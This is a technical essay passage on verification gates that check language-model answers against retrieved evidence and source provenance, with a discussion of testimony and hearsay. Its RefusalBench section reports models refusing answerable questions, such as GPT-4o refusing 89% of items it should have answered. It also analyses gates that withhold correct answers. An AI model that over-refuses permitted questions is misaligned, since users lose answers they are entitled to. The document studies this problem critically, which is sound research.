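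*CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for splitting a sentence into claims. Each claim should contain at most one checkable assertion, the claims together should cover the whole sentence, every name in the sentence should appear in at least one claim, and no two claims should repeat each other. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* adds that the claims should copy the answer word for word, because a model that rewords the answer may correct its errors. If the answer wrongly gives 1847 and the model changes it to 1874 in the claim, the claim passes the check but the error remains in the answer.

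Copying a claim word for word can also leave its meaning unclear. A checker that sees only "It opened in 1847" can't tell whether "it" is the lighthouse or the lifeboat station. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, and 13 (3.2%) were unclear without the surrounding text.

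If the answer cites sources, the software can test each claim against the passages cited for it. In the protocol of *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), a language model first picks out the sentences that can be checked against the sources. It then splits them into single facts and tests each fact against its citations. For each fact that passes, it also identifies which citations are needed to support it. This last step catches answers that cite five sources for a claim when only one supports it.

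Some systems shorten the documents before the model reads them, so a claim can match the summary even though the original does not support it. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests claims against both the summary and the original passages the summary cites. The stricter version of the test counts a claim with no cited passage as unsupported, without checking entailment. Methods that cite no sources therefore get an unsupported rate of 100%, even if the originals support every claim.

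The entailment test resembles the one semantic entropy uses to compare two answers, but it runs in only one direction, from passage to claim. It seems to fail more often than the splitting does. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) combined a trained 8-billion-parameter splitter with a specialised 7-billion-parameter checker, and counted a claim as supported only if all its parts were. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones, averaged 71% over six test settings, compared with 50% for guessing.

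Wrongly rejected claims add up if a single failure withholds the whole answer. Suppose a checker rejects 5% of supported claims, each independently. An answer with 20 supported claims then has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of being withheld. Removing only the claims that fail keeps the rest of the answer.

Checks of citations have found many claims to remove. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) reviews earlier work in which human annotators found that the cited sources did not fully support long medical answers in 50% to 90% of cases. It also cites a more recent evaluation in which most citations were correct, though longer answers tended to contain more claims that were not fully supported.

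### Sufficient documents, supported claims and true claims

People often confuse three properties: the documents contain enough to answer the question, a passage supports the claim, and the claim is true. Each can hold without at least one of the others.

| Document | Answer | Documents suffice? | Claim supported? | Claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logbook: "opened in 1874" | 1874 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
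| Guidebook: "opened in 1847" | 1847 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guidebook: "opened in 1847" | 1874 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual report with no date | 1874 | No | No | Yes |
| Letter: "opened in the 1870s" | In the 1870s | No | Yes | Yes |

Ten websites that copied the guidebook would all support 1847, so a gate also needs to know whether its sources share one origin.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the first property exactly. A set of documents $C$ is sufficient for a question $Q$ if and only if some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. It need not be true, so the guidebook is sufficient. A system can therefore judge sufficiency before it has an answer and without knowing the right one.

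Under this definition, documents are sufficient only if they settle the question. If someone asks which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes the documents sufficient. Documents that contradict each other are generally insufficient.

Documents are sufficient if they entail some answer to the question, even if it is not the answer under test. Joren and colleagues measured this difference on 115 questions with documents that people had labelled for sufficiency. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, judged sufficiency correctly for 93% of the questions, compared with 83% for an entailment model that also received the reference answer. The entailment model was right 94% of the time when it classed documents as sufficient, but it missed 27% of the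 sufficient ones. Some of the documents it missed may concern a different person with the same name, and so answer the question without entailing the reference answer.

A gate that withheld every answer when the documents are insufficient would discard many correct ones. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 were right 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient documents. Some of these correct answers come from the models' memory. But with insufficient documents, models also correctly answered some questions that they got wrong with no documents, presumably because a partial document supplied missing information.

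Their own gate therefore considers both sufficiency and the main model's confidence. A smaller model uses these signals to decide whether the main model should answer. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

### Breaking scientific claims into conditions

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a gate from the whole procedure and tested it on two collections. SciFact contains scientific claims with evidence sentences, and PubMedQA contains medical questions that a research abstract answers with yes, no or maybe. A language model breaks each input into conditions, usually two to four, and marks the ones that are critical to the conclusion. A separate entailment model then compares every condition $c_i$ with every evidence sentence $e_j$ and keeps the strongest result in each direction:

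$$s_i^{\text{ent}} = \max_j P(\text{entail} \mid c_i, e_j), \qquad s_i^{\text{con}} = \max_j P(\text{contradict} \mid c_i, e_j).$$

A condition counts as contradicted if $s_i^{\text{con}}$ reaches a fixed threshold. Otherwise it counts as supported if $s_i^{\text{ent}}$ reaches its own threshold, and as missing if neither score does. For SciFact, one contradicted critical condition refutes the claim, and the claim is supported only if all its critical conditions are. Any other pattern gives "not enough information". For PubMedQA, one supported critical condition is enough for a "yes" if none of the others is contradicted.

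The gate then withholds the verdict if its confidence is too low. Confidence is the largest gap between support and contradiction among the critical conditions:

$$\text{conf} = \max_{i \,\in\, \text{critical}} \bigl|\,s_i^{\text{ent}} - s_i^{\text{con}}\,\bigr|.$$

Taking the maximum creates a weakness when sources conflict. Suppose one document dates the lighthouse to 1874, another dates it to 1847, and the claim has two critical conditions.

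| Condition | Support | Contradiction | Gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn Head has a lighthouse | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.97 | Supported |
| It opened in 1874 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 | Contradicted |

The system refutes the claim with a confidence of 0.97, all of which comes from the undisputed fact that the lighthouse exists. If the rule used the smallest gap instead of the largest, confidence would be 0.01 and the gate would withhold the verdict. Abdaljalil and colleagues describe this alternative but prefer the largest gap, so that one clear contradiction is enough for a confident refutation.

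Researchers who tested six language models concluded that knowing when to abstain matters more for reliability than which model is used. Their PubMedQA results only partly support this. When the abstention gate withheld the least confident fifth of the verdicts, the error rate among the rest rose for all six models, for instance from 51.5% to 56.0% with GPT-4o mini. The gate lowered the error rate at stricter settings, but an operator who wants to answer most questions would do better without it.

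The SciFact results are harder to interpret because the correct label for every claim in the test seems to have been "not enough information". When Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off the entailment step, the system always returned that label and scored 100%. The full system scored about 40%, so it wrongly declared about 60% of the claims supported or refuted. This test can show how often the system gives false verdicts, but not whether it recognises real support.

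Splitting also seems to have lowered accuracy on PubMedQA, from 55% without it to 37.5% when Mistral Large wrote the conditions and 35% when GPT-5.2 did. A likely cause is the rule that one contradicted critical condition turns the answer into "no", since each extra condition gives the entailment model another chance to find a false contradiction. Abdaljalil and colleagues instead suggest that the unsplit version looks safer because it abstains earlier, but these accuracy figures cover all questions, with no abstentions. Consistent with this result, *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes the general hypothesis that splitting helps only if the system matches evidence to each part of the claim and judges the parts reliably, and can otherwise make the final verdict worse.

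### Flawed documents and irrelevant ones

Many systems rely on the answering model to check the evidence, instructing it to decline if the documents are inadequate. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow this instruction. It took questions that leading models answered correctly and used language models to introduce flaws into the questions or documents. In one example, a question about when the East India Company took control of India is changed to say only "the company", and a mention of a Dutch company is added to the passage.

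There are six kinds of flaw: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion that facts can't settle. Each has three levels of severity. A careful reader can resolve the mildest and should answer, but at the other two levels should decline to answer and name the flaw. One benchmark has 1,600 items with one source passage each, and the other has 1,506 items with ten passages each, some of them irrelevant.

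The main measure, refusal accuracy, counts a refusal only if the model names the right flaw. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score with one passage, at 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% with ten. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score with ten, at 47.4%. For a gate that only has to withhold bad answers, whether the model refuses matters more than whether it names the right flaw. The table gives both measures for six of the nine models that took the ten-passage test.

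| Model | Refused when it should | Refused when it should have answered | Refused and named the right flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 89% | 40% |
| Nova Pro | 90% | 80% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 54% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65% | 42% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 26% | 36% |
| Nova Premier | 46% | 21% | 28% |

GPT-4o refused nearly everything, so it caught almost all the bad items. The best measure of judgement here is the gap between the first two columns. Claude Sonnet 4 has the largest gap, at 27 percentage points, down from 57 with a single passage.

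Naming the flaw matters if the gate can do more than withhold a claim. If two documents disagree, a useful reply gives both dates, or says that neither document has one. Models were bad at noticing disagreement between documents. Of the questions they should have declined because of a contradiction, they answered an average of 12% when there was one passage and 44% when there were ten. More reasoning hardly helped. In the single-passage test, letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 4,096 tokens raised its refusal accuracy by less than one point.

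These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. An expert who checked 180 of the ten-passage items rejected about 12% of them as flawed. Errors at that rate can't explain a refusal accuracy below 50%, but they make small differences between models unreliable.

Irrelevant documents can cause the opposite problem, making a model withhold an answer it could give without them. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues gave small open models short factual questions, first alone and then with retrieved passages. One model could answer unaided when the 2022 Winter Olympics end, but it replied "I don't know" when given a passage about a new bobsleigh event at the same games.

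With no documents, Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the questions it was able to answer. It refused 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant passages, but again refused none when one of the ten was relevant. Among the questions it did answer, the share it got right was 41% with no documents, 17% with ten irrelevant passages, and 86% when one of the ten was relevant. Irrelevant passages therefore do harm mainly when there is no relevant passage among them.

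A system can avoid refusing some questions it could answer by first checking whether the model knows the answer without the documents. Zhou and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty with and without the passages, and applied a refusal threshold only if the model did not seem to know. With ten irrelevant passages, a plain uncertainty threshold made an untuned model refuse 77% of the questions it could answer, compared with 28% under the two-step rule. The two-step rule also raised the share of outcomes that were either right answers or proper refusals from 44% to 52%. But answers the model gives from memory may have no support in the documents.

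### Inside a composite gate

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, describes a gate that combines agreement and evidence in one score. It is simple enough to work through by hand, and it shows what goes wrong when a system averages different kinds of test. The gate uses three signals, each between 0 and 1:

- Self-consistency, $A$, is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority.
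- Paraphrase stability, $P$, is the word overlap between the answer to the original question and the answer to a reworded one.
- Citation coverage, $C$, is the share of the answer's content words that also appear in the supplied documents. It is 0 if there are none.

The gate computes a support deficit and blocks the answer if the deficit exceeds 0.55:

$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3}, \qquad \text{block if } S > 0.55.$$

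An answer therefore passes if the three signals average at least 0.45, that is, if they total at least 1.35. The table applies the rule to one set of reported values and three invented ones.

| Case | $A$ | $P$ | $C$ | Total | $S$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reported signals among conflict answers that passed | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 1.39 | 0.54 | Pass |
| Perfectly consistent answer, no documents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.33 | Pass |
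| Three matching answers, no documents, weak stability | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 1.35 | 0.55 | Pass |
| Varied answers that use the documents' words | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.33 | 0.56 | Block |

The first row explains the gate's worst result. When two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each picked one source's answer, and the gate let through 7 of 10 such answers for each model. Hintsanen reports that the three signals for these answers were at least 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26. An answer with all three minimum values would barely pass. Citation coverage gave little protection because the chosen answer appeared in the documents.

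The second row shows a more basic fault. A model that always writes 1847 without any document passes easily, because its perfect consistency score more than offsets its zero for evidence. The gate is meant to measure support, but it will pass any error that the model repeats in stable enough wording.

#### What 50 questions can show

Hintsanen tested the gate on 50 handwritten questions, ten in each of five groups. In one group, the documents contained the answer. In another, they were empty or lacked the answer. In a third, they contradicted each other, and in a fourth, they covered the topic but not the answer. In the last, they lacked the answer and the prompt demanded a confident reply. The right response was to answer the ten questions in the first group and withhold an answer to the other 40. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, OpenAI models that are several generations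 old.

Each model ran with no safeguard, with an instruction to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, with the gate alone, and with both the instruction and the gate. With both, the system withheld the answer if the model abstained or the gate rejected the answer. Each cell gives accuracy, which includes correct abstentions, followed by the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly or answered when it should have abstained.

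| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62% / 38% | 98% / 0% | 80% / 20% | 98% / 0% |
| GPT-4o | 70% / 30% | 98% / 0% | 82% / 18% | 98% / 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% / 50% | 94% / 6% | 76% / 24% | 96% / 4% |

Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms. The table doesn't support this, because the instruction alone did just as well on the two stronger models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the combination got only one more question right in 150 trials, and it used about 22 calls to the model per question.

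The accuracy of the gate alone is also less impressive than it looks. A system that never answered would score 80% with no hallucinations, because 40 of the 50 questions should go unanswered. The gate matched that score on GPT-4o mini, beat it by one question on GPT-4o, and fell short of it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Unlike that system, the gate answered all ten answerable questions.

Ten questions per group is too few to estimate error rates precisely. The gate blocked none of the ten answerable questions, but a gate that wrongly blocked 26% of such questions would still block none of ten about one time in twenty. The 7 errors in 10 on conflicting sources are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The instruction's 10% rate of excessive caution on the two GPT-4o models corresponds to a single question. The test shows that the gate can fail on conflicting sources, and the arithmetic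 explains why, but it doesn't establish how often any of these failures would happen in use.

#### A test that counts true answers as errors

A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA and gave the models no documents. Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. With no safeguard, all three models answered all 100 questions, so their hallucination rate was 100%. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini withheld every answer, but GPT-3.5 Turbo withheld only 62. The gate withheld 98 to 100 answers for each model.

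Hintsanen takes this as evidence that the gate sets a minimum level of abstention regardless of the model's ability. But a one-line rule that blocks every answer when there are no documents would score 100 with no extra calls. The result also seems to conflict with the second row of the earlier table, where an answer without documents passes. Citation coverage was zero throughout the test, so the blocked answers must have had consistency and stability totals below 1.35.

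A likely reason for the high abstention rate is that answers to TruthfulQA questions tend to run to a sentence or more, and the gate measures stability by shared words. If the software also treated differently worded answers as disagreeing, three versions of one answer would give $A = 0.33$. Even perfect stability would then bring the total to only 1.33, and the gate would block the answer regardless of its meaning. A short answer that stays the same, such as a date, would pass, so the high abstention rate may not carry over to questions with brief answers.

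The combined system also let through two answers from GPT-4o mini in this test, although the instruction alone let through none. The combined system is supposed to block an answer whenever either of its checks would, so it should have let through none as well. Either the model answered differently on a fresh run or the software didn't follow the stated rule. In both cases, chance could produce a difference larger than the one question that the combination gained in the main test.

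### Combining tests without hiding a failure

An average lets a high score on one test make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable when the tests measure the same thing with different errors, as several entailment models would. But consistency and evidence are different, and no amount of consistency shows that a document supports a claim. Learned weights, which Hintsanen suggests as an improvement, would not solve this, because a weighted sum still lets one score make up for another.

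A separate minimum for each signal solves it. If the gate required a citation coverage of at least 0.5 in addition to the total, the answer with no documents would fail however often the model repeated it. Word overlap is still a poor measure of support, since "the lighthouse did not open in 1874" shares nearly all its words with the claim that it did. An entailment test would catch that case, but it would miss conflicting sources if it used only the most supportive passage, because one of the two sources does entail the answer. The gate also has to search the documents for contradictions, as Hintsanen recommends. Muhamed and colleagues' results suggest that a general model may do this badly across many passages.

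Separate tests bring a choice about what to do when they disagree. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the shares of good answers that two tests wrongly reject. If the gate blocks when either test objects, its rate of false refusals $f$ satisfies

$$\max(f_1, f_2) \le f \le \min(1,\, f_1 + f_2),$$

and if the two tests make their mistakes independently, $f = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)$. The table assumes that each test wrongly rejects 10% of good answers and misses 20% of bad ones.

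| Rule | Good answers blocked | If independent | Bad answers passed | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either test objects | 10–20% | 19% | 0–20% | 4% |
| Block only if both object | 0–10% | 1% | 20–40% | 36% |

Figures that assume two tests fail independently are optimistic when both tests miss the same errors. Self-consistency and paraphrase stability both miss an error that the model always repeats, so adding one to the other catches few of these errors and still adds false refusals. An evidence check fails for different reasons, such as a wrong document or a bad entailment judgement, so adding it to either test is more useful.

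Hintsanen also suggests recovering some good answers by letting the gate overrule the model's refusal when the support deficit is very low. In the main test, however, the model's refusal was what stopped the answers based on conflicting sources. A model that sticks firmly to one source can have a low deficit, so the override could release some of the answers that most need blocking. It would be safer if it required a passage that entails the answer and a search that finds no passage contradicting it.

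## First-hand reports, third-party reports and independent sources

An entailment check can't distinguish ten copies of the Tarn Head guidebook from ten independent sources. To weigh such evidence, a gate needs information about who established the fact and how the claim reached each source.

A first-hand report comes from a source that established the fact directly, such as a lighthouse keeper who lit the lamp on the first night and recorded it in the logbook. A relayed report comes from a source that got the claim from someone else. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026), which tests whether models notice that several pages depend on one weak source, calls the first kind testimony and the second hearsay. The origin of a claim is the first report in the chain that passed it on. Sources are independent if they did not get the claim from one another or from a common origin.

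The same source can be first-hand for one claim and not for another. The guidebook's author saw the colour of the tower but read the opening date somewhere. A newspaper that interviews a minister is a first-hand source for what the minister said, but not for whether it is true.

### Two meanings of "third party"

"Third party" can mean someone who repeats a claim or someone who has no stake in it. "Third-party support" has the first meaning here because it consists only of relayed reports. A buyer who asks for third-party testing has the second meaning in mind and wants a tester with no stake. The table separates the two meanings for a company's benchmark score.

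| Report of the score | First-hand? | Stake in the score? |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes its own measurement | Yes | Yes |
| An outside laboratory publishes its own measurement | Yes | No |
| A reseller repeats the company's figure | No | Yes |
| A magazine repeats the company's figure | No | No |

A gate needs a record of which sources repeat others to count its evidence correctly. The magazine has no stake, but its article adds no second measurement. The gate must also account for stakes when deciding how far a single report should raise its confidence. The original source's stake matters most, so the company's figure is no more neutral when a neutral magazine repeats it. The laboratory's score is better evidence than the company's because the laboratory both measured the product and has nothing to gain, provided that the company did not pay for a favourable result.

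### What five reports are worth

A claim with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 4. Each report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the report would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. For the $i$-th report $R_i$ of a claim $C$, the ratio is

$$L_i = \frac{P(R_i \mid C, R_1, \dots, R_{i-1})}{P(R_i \mid \text{not } C, R_1, \dots, R_{i-1})}.$$

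The formula includes the earlier reports because they may explain the new one. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 4 and a first-hand report triples them. Five independent reports multiply the odds by $3^5 = 243$, which gives 243 to 4, or 98%. If four of the five sources copy the first, they would repeat its claim whether or not it was true, so each copy has a ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 4, or 43%.

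A source can have a ratio of 1 without copying everything. A website that repeats 40% of the guidebook's true claims and 40% of its false ones adds no evidence about which claims are true. An editor who checks the claims does add evidence, and the ratio is 2 if the editor repeats 90% of the true claims and 45% of the false ones.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 | 20% |
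| One first-hand report | 3 | 43% |
| One first-hand report and four copies | 3 | 43% |
| Five pages that go back to two independent reports | 9 | 69% |
| One first-hand report and four editors who each check it | 48 | 92% |
| Five independent first-hand reports | 243 | 98% |

The row with four editors applies only if they check separately. If all four phone the same press officer, that counts as one check.

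The size of the ratio also depends on which mistakes a source tends to make. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, work out how a rational reader should respond when a source gives the answer $v$ and the reader is comparing it with another answer $y$. The logarithm of the odds should rise by

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r} - \ln \nu(v \mid y),$$

where $r$ is the probability that the source is right, and $\nu(v \mid y)$ is the probability that it gives $v$ if the truth is $y$ and it makes a mistake. Take a source that is right 60% of the time. If the true year is 1874, swapped digits might turn it into 1847 in half of the source's mistakes. A report of 1847 then multiplies the odds of 1847 against 1874 by $0.6/(0.4 \times 0.5) = 3$. If only one mistake in twenty produced 1847, the factor would be 30. Independent sources that agree on 1847 are therefore weaker evidence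 than independent sources that agree on a year nobody would write by accident.

A report becomes weaker evidence as it passes through more people, even if they are all honest. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that confidence in a claim should fall as the chain gets longer, because everyone's reasons for trusting the previous person are fallible. They add that claims tend to change along the way without anyone noticing. Suppose a claim has only two possible versions, a witness gives the right one 75% of the time, and each person who passes it on swaps the versions one time in ten. Hearing a version directly from the witness triples the odds that it is right, raising a probability of 20% to 43%. Hearing it after five people have passed it on multiplies the odds by only 1.4, raising 20% to 26%.

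In practice, a gate can count origins instead of pages. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, define such a count for an archive in which each record lists its parents, the records it came from:

$$\text{Roots}(r) = \begin{cases} \{r\} & \text{if } r \text{ has no parents} \\ \bigcup_{p \,\in\, \text{parents}(r)} \text{Roots}(p) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

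A claim copied through five summaries still has only one original source. Counting original sources can still overstate how independent the evidence is. Web pages often omit where they got a claim, so a gate that treats every page without a citation as an original source will count many copies as independent evidence. Two separate original sources may also share a bias.

### The argument for refusing relayed claims

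An operator might decide to withhold every claim that has only third-party support. The argument for this rule has three premises:

- Asserting a claim invites the reader to rely on it.
- A relayed report carries no more warrant than its origin, where warrant means whatever entitles someone to believe the claim.
- The model cannot check the origin.

The conclusion that the model should not assert the claim follows only if we also assume that nobody should invite reliance on a claim whose origin they cannot check.

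#### Asserting invites reliance

In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) make this premise part of a formal model of AI systems, in which an assertion selects what the system presents for a user to rely on. They distinguish whether a claim is reliable from whether a particular use of it is justified. In their example, an agent checks a passport application and records that it is ready, and the applicant then edits a required field. The record may still be true of the old draft, but it does not justify submitting the new one.

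Some philosophers hold that telling someone a fact amounts to a guarantee, which helps to justify the hearer's belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes an objection from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. An eavesdropper receives no guarantee, but seems to have just as good a reason to believe what was said as the person addressed, if both have the same background knowledge. If so, the guarantee makes the speaker responsible without giving the hearer any extra evidence.

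Philosophers disagree more about what standard a speaker must meet before asserting something. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Timothy Williamson's rule is that one must assert something only if one knows it. This would explain why a speaker seems to retreat when changing "it opened in 1847" to "it probably opened in 1847". Lackey and others think a speaker can properly assert something without knowing it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* lists accounts on which the standard varies with context.

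Even Williamson's rule allows relayed claims. Williamson is among the philosophers who hold that if a speaker knows a fact, and a hearer believes it on the speaker's word with no reason for doubt, the hearer knows it too. Someone at the end of an unbroken chain of such reports may therefore assert the claim. The rule counts against claims whose chain is broken, and it leaves open what to do when nobody can tell whether the chain is broken.

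#### A relayed report carries no more warrant than its origin

Lackey gives two well-known cases against the idea that testimony only passes knowledge on. In one, a creationist teacher gives pupils an accurate account of human evolution from textbooks without believing it. The pupils seem to learn a fact that their teacher does not know. The premise still holds, because the warrant comes from the researchers behind the textbooks and the teacher only relays it.

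In the other case, which is harder to dismiss, an optometrist wrongly tells a patient that eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and tells a friend. Her own belief is unjustified, since she had good reason to distrust her eyes, but the friend, who knows nothing of the warning, seems justified in believing her. Justification has increased as the claim passed from her to her friend, but reliability has not, because her eyes were working all along. A gate meant to limit wrong answers needs reliability.

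Copied reports can also provide evidence about how reliable their source is. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that people who merely follow another person's opinion add no weight to it. David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle can fail, for example when the people who repeat a claim choose their sources well.

Suppose an origin is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful origin reports the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false, while a careless one reports it half the time either way. The report alone multiplies the odds that the claim is true by $0.7/0.3 = 2.3$. An editor who knows nothing about the claim, but who repeats 90% of what careful origins report and 30% of what careless ones report, raises the factor to $0.48/0.12 = 4$. More editors like this one raise it further, but never above 9, the factor for an origin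 known to be careful, because their repetition is evidence only about whether the origin is careful.

This limit does not apply to an editor who checks the claim itself, because the check is new evidence. The premise therefore holds only for those who repeat a claim without checking it. Sperber and colleagues similarly argue that some institutions filter claims better than individuals would by themselves.

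#### The model cannot check the origin

A system with retrieval can often follow a chain of citations to the last document and check whether it contains the claim. It usually can't question the witness or repeat the measurement, but most human readers can't either.

Philosophers disagree about how much a hearer must check before believing a speaker. Reductionists require positive reasons to trust the speaker, and these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. If Bill vouches for Alice and Carly vouches for Bill, the hearer still needs a reason to trust Carly. A language model that learns only from text would rarely meet this requirement, since its grounds for trusting one text are mostly other texts. Non-reductionists, including C. A. J. Coady, say that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt. The Metanexus review *The Epistemology of Testimony* describes Coady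 as placing testimony largely on a par with perception and memory.

Reductionism seems too strict for a traveller who reasonably believes a stranger's directions to a hotel, while non-reductionism seems too lax for a reader who believes an anonymous blogger. Sperber and colleagues suggest a middle position by comparing conversation to walking down a crowded street. People trust others not to walk into them, but they keep half an eye on everyone and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly. A gate could similarly let relayed claims through by default and check them more closely when there is no named origin, the versions conflict, or several pages share the same unusual wording.

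#### Must a speaker have checked?

Lackey's *Doctor* case supports the assumption that a speaker should have examined the grounds for a claim. An oncologist returns from a day off, and a competent student tells her, without giving any details, that a patient has pancreatic cancer. She tells the patient the diagnosis. Lackey accepts that the oncologist may know it is correct, but thinks she should not assert it flatly, because an oncologist should be able to explain a diagnosis at least in part.

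Bird and Hills (2024) disagree in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*. They describe a haematologist whose laboratory sends only the result when a blood test is straightforward, and the full data when it is not. She would reach the same result in every straightforward case, so reading the data would waste her time. She can properly tell the patient that he is anaemic from the result alone. They argue that science and medicine could not work if experts never asserted what they knew only from colleagues.

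They do accept that an expert can owe more in some settings. If a committee invites an engineer to explain why a space shuttle broke up, it expects an answer that draws on the engineer's own expertise. But if the engineer mentions the same cause in passing, as an example in testimony about a different machine, the engineer can rely on a colleague's word. The right form of answer for a gate therefore depends partly on what the reader thinks the system did. A reader who asked it to investigate a date would be misled if it had only copied a guidebook, but a reader who asked what date the guidebook gives would not be.

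#### Hearsay in court

The US Federal Rules of Evidence define hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. The definition includes first-hand accounts, such as an eyewitness's letter, as well as relayed reports. American courts exclude hearsay by default, largely because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement.

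The hearsay rule has many exceptions, however, including business records routinely made at the time by someone with knowledge of the events, many public records, and statements patients make to get medical treatment. In each case the circumstances give some reason to expect accuracy. When one hearsay statement contains another, each needs its own exception. English civil courts instead admit hearsay and decide how much weight to give it. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, they must consider, among other things, two factors that correspond to the two meanings of "third party": whether the statement passed through several people and whether anyone involved had a motive to misrepresent the facts.

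The law therefore supports examining each link in the chain of reports and giving more credit to records made by people who had the knowledge and a reason to get them right. It gives little support to a rule that refuses every relayed claim.

### Objections to the rule

The most serious objection to the rule is that most knowledge is second-hand. People know their own date of birth, the distance to the Moon and the result of last night's match because someone told them. A system that retrieves documents rarely finds a report by the person who established a fact, so a gate that followed the rule strictly would have very low coverage and would withhold many claims that are as certain as any.

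David Coady (2006), in *Rumour Has It*, argues that the usual reasons for disbelieving rumours are very weak, and that rumours are an irreplaceable source of justified belief. A review of *What to Believe Now* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* replies that an interesting and plausible claim can spread for reasons unrelated to its truth. In terms of likelihood ratios, a rumour is evidence only to the extent that people pass on true claims more readily than false ones. They probably do in a small office where everyone saw what happened, but they may not among strangers online, and a gate usually cannot measure the difference.

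Finally, the argument concerns assertion, so it gives no reason to withhold a weaker statement. "The guidebook gives 1847" is a different claim from "the lighthouse opened in 1847", and a system that has read the guidebook can check it directly. Alpay and Alpay make the same distinction in their archive, which can admit a quotation as a quotation without admitting its content as fact. This objection changes the rule the most, because the system can choose a weaker wording instead of staying silent.

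### Three cases

Suppose a news agency reports that a bridge has closed, and forty newspapers print the story without checking it. This counts as one report, and the strict rule would withhold the claim if the agency had only repeated what an official said. But one good report can be enough. If the agency's track record means its reports multiply the odds by 50, a claim that began at odds of 1 to 4 reaches a probability of 93%, even without the newspapers. The best answer names the agency. If a second agency sent its own reporter to the bridge and also reported it closed, the system can assert the closure without attribution.

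Suppose several social network accounts write that a named teacher, who is a private person, has a serious illness, and none gives a source. Here the rule correctly leads the system to withhold the claim, and attribution does not help. "People online report that she is ill" would be accurate, but it would spread the rumour without helping the reader judge it. If the teacher has announced the illness publicly, the system can attribute the claim to her as a first-hand report. Evidence that a claim about someone's health is true still does not settle whether the system should repeat it, because that is a question of privacy.

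A system should assert the gravitational constant given in a physics textbook, about $6.674 \times 10^{-11}$ in standard units, even though the strict rule would require withholding it. The value probably came, as in most other textbooks, from an international committee that compiles such constants, so all the textbooks together count as roughly one source. But the committee's value combines measurements by separate laboratories with published methods, so the evidence behind it comes from many sources.

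The constant can be traced back to independent measurements, while the rumour has no traceable origin. The number of people repeating each claim doesn't distinguish them, since both may have thousands of repeaters. Sperber and colleagues call it "an obvious circularity" when people accept and pass on a claim only because others do.

### The ladder of answer licences

An answer licence is the strongest form of statement that the evidence permits. Jiao and colleagues use a cautious version in their test. Direct or verified evidence may permit an assertion, a first-hand report permits attribution, and a relayed or unverified report permits only a hedge. The system must also label any inference as an inference. They present these rules as a convention for their task, not a general theory of assertion.

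Read strictly, their version would require the system to hedge when it states the gravitational constant, unless the textbook counted as verified evidence. The ladder below treats a relayed claim as verified if it traces back to reliable or independent first-hand reports. It also adds a lowest rung, at which the system withholds the claim.

| Licence | Evidence that permits it | Example |
|---|---|---|
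| Assert | A first-hand source with a good record and no conflicting evidence, or independent origins that agree | "The lighthouse opened in 1874." |
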